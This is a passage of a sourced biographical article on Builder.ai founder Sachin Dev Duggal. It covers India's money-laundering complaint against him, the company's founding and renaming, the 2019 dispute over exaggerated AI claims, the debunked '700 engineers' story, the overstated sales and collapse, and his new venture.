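The ED had filed its main prosecution complaint on 18 December 2024, asking a special court to try Venugopal Dhoot and 12 others for money laundering. The complaint did not name Duggal. The court took it up on 10 February 2026 and issued notices to those named, according to Free Press Journal's *ED Files Chargesheet In ₹61,700 Crore Videocon Bank Fraud*.

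On 22 April 2026 the Enforcement Directorate (ED) announced that it had filed a supplementary complaint with Duggal as an accused. Lokmat Times reported that the ED filed it before Special Judge Dig Vinay Singh at Delhi's Rouse Avenue court. According to ThePrint, the ED described the documents Duggal had sent as "partial and evasive".

Some coverage of the complaint contradicts the judgment on the earlier history. ThePrint dated the first complaint to December 2025, a year late, and Laffaz wrote that the High Court had cancelled the warrant in December 2024 on jurisdictional grounds.

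Laffaz reported that Duggal's representative said they could not comment before a judge heard the complaint, but expected that "these baseless charges shall be dismissed". NeuronFeed's *Builder.ai founder Sachin Dev Duggal named in Indian money laundering complaint* cites the Financial Times for the refusal to comment. By early December 2026, no public report had appeared that the court had taken up the complaint against Duggal, that he had replied more fully, or that any court had found against him in the Videocon case.

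## Engineer.ai and Builder.ai: founding, name, title and posts to 2025

After Nivio, Duggal started Shoto, a photo-sharing company that BusinessCloud places in San Francisco. MoneyWeek calls it short-lived. Accounts of Duggal's career mention Shoto mostly because his search for developers there led him to Engineer.ai.

Builder.ai told Inc42 that Engineer.ai Corp. was incorporated in Delaware in late 2015 and started operating at about the same time. Many accounts give 2016, including *Builder.ai founder and 'chief wizard' Sachin Dev Duggal steps down as CEO* (Coulter, 2025). Duggal's own statements vary more. According to his CogX biography, he has financed the company since 2012. In *#BuilderPromise*, an open letter from 2019, he wrote of giving it "the past 5 years", which implies 2014. When he stepped down in 2025, he spoke of "eight years of growth", which implies about 2017. The Delaware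 date is the most reliable because anyone can check it against the state's register. The earlier dates may include his time on the idea or the work of an older Indian company, SD Squared.

### SD Squared and Saurabh Dhoot

Saurabh Dhoot, the co-founder of Nivio, held shares in the consulting company SD Squared from 2003. In November 2008 a member of Duggal's family bought 40,000 new shares for Rs 400,000. According to the ED, this reduced Dhoot's 5,000 shares to 10% of the company, so he must have owned half of it before. Dhoot then passed his shares to Sudarshan Appliances, which the ED calls a Videocon company. But Builder.ai said in its *Responses To Inc42 From Builder.AI About ED Probe* that neither Dhoot nor Videocon had ever held shares in it.

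Engineer.ai had no outside investors in its early years, and SD Squared helped it borrow. Builder.ai said advisers had told Duggal to make SD Squared the Indian subsidiary because it had a trading history. He then obtained a bank credit line, with a mortgage on a relative's house as further support. In his 2019 letter, Duggal had written that he mortgaged "my house".

The restructuring took nearly two years. In March 2017 SD Squared issued new shares to a Mauritian company in the Engineer.ai group, which gave that company a 95% stake. By December 2018 a British company, Engineer.ai Global Limited, had bought out both the Mauritian company and Sudarshan. SD Squared stopped consulting and changed its name to Engineer.ai India.

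The ED has questioned why Sudarshan received Rs 65 a share when the other shares sold for Rs 15.25. Builder.ai said both sellers got the same price, which an independent valuer had set. At the prices the ED cites, the difference on 5,000 shares is less than Rs 250,000, or a few thousand dollars.

Some Indian coverage calls Dhoot a co-founder of Builder.ai, probably because he had owned half of the business that became its Indian arm. Builder.ai dated its history from 2015, seven years after he sold his shares in SD Squared. It described him as a consultant who generally worked no more than two weeks a month, and said his stake, acquired through share options, peaked at about 0.1%.

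Dhoot was nevertheless on the board of Engineer.ai Corp. from October 2018 to December 2022, and for part of that time the company listed him on some of its bank accounts. This made him more than an occasional adviser, though not a founder. Duggal's publicity added to the confusion. NOAH Conference called Duggal "Co-Founder" in 2019, and so did the World Governments Summit in 2024, without naming another founder. His 2019 letter gives his title as "Founder".

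Builder.ai also acknowledged one Videocon customer, the satellite television business Videocon d2h. It had built customer-management software and an app for d2h for less than $1 million. The company said this was not a related-party transaction, meaning a deal with people who control or help to run the company. Dish TV took over Videocon d2h in March 2018, seven months before Dhoot joined the board, which supports that answer.

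### The change of name

Builder.ai was only ever a trading name, and the legal names stayed the same. Companies House's *Filing history for ENGINEER.AI GLOBAL LIMITED* still listed the British subsidiary under its old name in March 2025. Greig Robertson, who worked on the company's website, nevertheless wrote in *We have a new name! Your official introduction to Builder.ai* that it had "officially changed the company name".

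MoneyWeek reports that a dispute with Robert Holdheim, the former chief business officer, prompted the new name. Holdheim sued in Los Angeles in February 2019, according to The Next Web (2019). But Lakshmi Devan, a content manager at Builder.ai, wrote that the company began to review its identity in January 2019, and her article reproduces slides that she dates to a workshop that month. Duggal told NOAH Conference that he made the "difficult call in March" because customers had to keep track of one name for the company and others for its products.

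If Devan's dates are right, the lawsuit cannot have started the review, though it could have influenced the decision in March. Holdheim's quarrel with Duggal must also have begun before the lawsuit. Devan was writing for the company, apparently in 2020, when it had good reason to prefer a branding explanation. MoneyWeek offers no evidence for its version beyond the order of events, so the cause remains unproven.

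The new name became public some time after the company chose it. Duggal said that thinking about the change took four months and launching it took a few weeks, but the Wall Street Journal still called the company "Engineer.ai" in mid-August. By the NOAH conference in London later that year, he was speaking for Builder.ai.

### What Duggal said the company did

Duggal's central idea was that most apps need the same parts, such as a login page or a payment screen, so nobody should have to write them again. A customer chose an existing app that resembled the one they wanted and then picked features from a library. According to Robertson, the library had 500 reusable features. Software calculated a price and a timetable, which the customer could accept in a browser. The company then passed the job to developers at outside firms, who adapted the ready-made parts and wrote whatever was missing.

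The 2019 letter gives an example of the possible savings. The company took a little over six weeks to build a platform for the estate of the jazz musician Miles Davis. It then reused much of the code for Fader Fort, an event, and finished that job in five to seven days.

Duggal said the company used AI mainly to plan and manage this work. A small neural network helped interpret customers' requests and set prices. Other programs graded developers and assigned them to projects, and facial recognition checked that the person doing the work was the one the company had approved.

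By 2023 Duggal was measuring progress by the number of people an app required. In an interview with Warnock (2023), *Why this AI founder calls himself chief wizard instead of CEO*, he put the number at "between 1.2 and 1.8 people" and hoped to reduce it to between 0.5 and 0.8. He also said projects took three to four months, compared with 12 to 18 at traditional firms. If both figures describe the same projects, a typical app took roughly four to seven person-months of work. Duggal did not say how large these apps were, so the comparison with other firms is hard to test.

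He was fairly cautious about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. He told Warnock that Builder.ai put "really tight boxes" around outside models because they generate false information, and that some older models worked better. He was less restrained on stage. At Davos in January 2024, he called generative AI "the cape that you make people superheroes with", Bloomberg Law reported. That April he compared public alarm about AI to the 18th-century fear of steam engines, according to Fortune (2024), and attributed ChatGPT's success to an interface that was easy to try.

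### The 2019 dispute

In August 2019, The Wall Street Journal's *AI Startup Boom Raises Questions of Exaggerated Tech Savvy* (Purnell and Olson, 2019) reported that current and former employees said Engineer.ai exaggerated its AI to attract customers and investors. According to the passage reproduced by Slashdot (2019), company documents and staff suggested that engineers in India and elsewhere, rather than AI, assembled most of the code.

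The Next Web reported that, according to people familiar with the company, it had begun building the necessary AI only two months earlier. According to Inc42's *AI-Driven Or Sham?*, employees also said that the pricing system was conventional software and that the company had no natural language processing (software that interprets ordinary writing).

Duggal replied that "we have always said Human-Assisted AI", and that the company had never claimed to automate software development. His CogX biography, from when the company still traded as Engineer.ai, lends this some support because it uses the same phrase. According to the letter, fully automatic programming was at least seven years away.

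But Duggal had also made a much stronger claim. According to The Next Web, he said AI had done 82% of the work on one event's app in under an hour, after which engineers needed five weeks for the rest. The 82% may have been the share of features that came ready-made from the library, and copying those would not have required AI. It can't have measured effort, because the rest of the work took far longer. Inc42 instead reported the claim as 82% of the apps the company made in 2017.

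The letter is most convincing on pricing. It states that about 1% of customers had bought custom software without speaking to anyone before the first project meeting, which would be difficult without an automatic quotation system. It is much weaker on coding, the subject of the Journal's main finding, because RunEngine, the company's tool for joining blocks of code without human help, was still "soon-to-launch".

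In the letter, Duggal also defended his claim to have worked at Deutsche Bank at 17. He said a reporter had doubted it until the company sent emails from 2001 to 2005. Those emails would be better evidence of a connection with the bank than anything in his biographies. But he was probably 18 by 2001, and he did not mention the currency trading system in the letter.

At the NOAH Conference he compared the company's promises with advertising slogans. He said that nobody grows wings after drinking Red Bull, and that a company's aspirations differ from where it stands today. The comparison fits "as easy as ordering pizza", but a customer could reasonably have taken the 82% figure literally. In 2023 he told Warnock he was "glad" the Journal's article had come out, because it had helped the company focus.

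Besides his claims about the technology, Holdheim said the company had dismissed him after he confronted Duggal about misuse of funds. MoneyWeek reports that he also accused Duggal of keeping two sets of books and transferring money to private accounts. The company denied any misrepresentation, called Holdheim a "terminated employee" and promised to defend the case vigorously. The parties later settled, so no court ruled on his allegations.

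### The 700 engineers

After Builder.ai collapsed, a story spread that its AI assistant, Natasha, had really been 700 Indian engineers pretending to be a machine. BusinessCloud and MoneyWeek repeated versions of it. The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter also repeated the story, then corrected it a week later in *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*. That article cites the Financial Times, which traced the claim to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast.

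Several former Builder.ai engineers told The Pragmatic Engineer that about 15 people, mostly in Britain, had built Natasha's code generator, which used the GPT and Claude language models. It planned a task, wrote tests, generated the code and submitted it for review only if the tests passed. The process took a few minutes. The company announced the tool in December 2023 and demonstrated it in videos in April 2024.

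Hundreds of human developers did work for the company, but in other jobs. Around 300 were employees, many of whom built in-house versions of products such as Slack and Zoom. Another 500 to 1,000 built apps for customers, working through outsourcing firms in countries including India, Vietnam and Poland. The number 700 may have come from this second group. Builder.ai had promoted Natasha in 2021 as working with a "network of geeks", so it had not hidden the developers from customers.

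The former engineers had reputations to protect, and some feared the story would hurt their job prospects. Still, their account is detailed and fits the company's earlier publicity. It is also plausible, since by 2024 a language model could write code far faster than a person pretending to be one. But their account doesn't address the Journal's report, which concerned the company's technology in 2019, before these models were available. It also doesn't show how much of a typical customer's app Natasha wrote.

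The engineers also said that staff disagreed about whether the main product was Natasha or the custom development service, and that some outside developers billed for hours they had not worked. Yash Mittal, a former associate product director, wrote that the company spent nearly two years getting the overbilling under control. One developer had trusted the leadership partly because he believed Duggal was EY's "World Entrepreneur of the Year", a title Duggal never won.

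### Chief wizard and chief executive

Duggal brought the title "chief wizard" with him from Nivio. SiliconIndia called him Nivio's "Founder and Chief Wizard" in 2012, while his World Economic Forum biography gave his formal post as president and chief executive. He also used a conventional title at Builder.ai, introducing himself in the 2019 letter as "the CEO and Founder".

In 2023 Duggal told Warnock that he preferred "wizard" because it made conversations less formal and because he felt he was "still not qualified to be a CEO". He said he did not want the CEO title until he knew he would not "screw this up". But he was already doing the job, and he had used the title four years earlier.

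| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| Around 2012 | Founder and "chief wizard" of Nivio |
| From the founding to February 2025 | Chief executive of Engineer.ai, later Builder.ai, also known as "chief wizard" |
| Until 11 March 2025 | Director of the British subsidiary, Engineer.ai Global Limited |
| After February 2025 | "Chief wizard" of Builder.ai, with a seat on its board |

Duggal presented his departure as chief executive as a planned change, telling the Financial Times, in a statement quoted by Coulter, that the subject had been "under discussion for some time". Bloomberg Law reported that he was pushed out. Companies House records show that his successor, Manpreet Ratia, joined the British subsidiary's board on 7 February, almost three weeks before the announcement, and that Duggal left the board on 11 March, which may be why some reports place his departure in March.

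He also lost most of his power over the parent company. Bloomberg reported at the end of March that Builder.ai had cut its board from nine seats to five and asked Duggal to give up four of the five seats he had controlled.

### The collapse

Builder.ai had raised more than $450 million, but by late 2024 it needed to borrow. Lenders led by the Israeli firm Viola Credit provided $50 million. According to Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025), the company had told the lenders to expect 2024 sales of $220 million, but actual sales were about $50 million.

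The Pragmatic Engineer quotes a Financial Times report that the company was preparing to restate its 2023 sales from $180 million to about $45 million. These figures were more serious than a badly wrong forecast, which can still be honest, because they covered a year that was already over.

The British subsidiary's filings had shown signs of disorder before then. The subsidiary submitted its accounts for the year to March 2023 in August 2024, more than seven months late, after the registrar had, for the third time in four years, begun to strike it off. The delays left investors with fewer up-to-date figures to check, though late accounts are common at start-ups and do not prove fraud.

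In May 2025 Viola took $37 million from Builder.ai's accounts, leaving $5 million, Ratia said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). The company announced its insolvency that month. In June its American parent filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells the remaining assets. The parent had more than $50 million in liabilities, according to Zigterman's *AI Coding App Co. Hits Ch. 7 After Legal Challenges* (2025).

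Federal prosecutors in Manhattan had already asked for the company's accounting policies and a list of its customers, according to Bloomberg's *US Prosecutors Sought Builder.ai Data After Sales Overstated* (2025). The request was not a charge against the company or Duggal. A former employee told Combs, in *Subpoenas issued before Builder.ai declared insolvency*, that prosecutors were looking into inflated sales and "round tripping", in which companies buy from each other to make their sales look larger. Bloomberg had reported an allegation of round tripping between Builder.ai and the Indian company VerSe, which VerSe denied.

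Duggal first responded publicly in a LinkedIn message to former staff. "If I didn't listen, if I was short, if I was unreasonable – I'm sorry," he wrote, according to Combs. He added that he did not think the story was over, and the Financial Times reported that he was exploring a deal to buy the company. He later said that the successes belonged to his team and "the failures were mine", according to MoneyWeek.

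He has since spread the blame more widely, telling Austin that "two versions of reality" had existed inside Builder.ai and complaining of "leaders with amnesia" who reshaped events. He named nobody and did not address the sales figures in that interview.

### SecondBrain

People familiar with the talks told Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, that Duggal was discussing a new business with investors. According to BusinessCloud's summary of that report, one of them said the business was called SecondBrain, and another said it would help businesses use AI to develop software. Duggal rejected that description and said his "early work in neurosymbolic AI is a spectrum away from this". Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with explicit rules and concepts that a program can reason about.

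The company is now called SeKondBrain AI and operates from Dubai, according to Spill. The shared memory it is building is also meant to show how a team reached its decisions. Duggal told Spill, "Tokens are sand. Concepts are Lego." Tokens are the fragments of text that language models process. His publicity for Builder.ai had also compared its reusable features to Lego. He told Austin that he had given free equity to many of Builder.ai's former employees and other stakeholders, but Austin does not say how much or name any customers.
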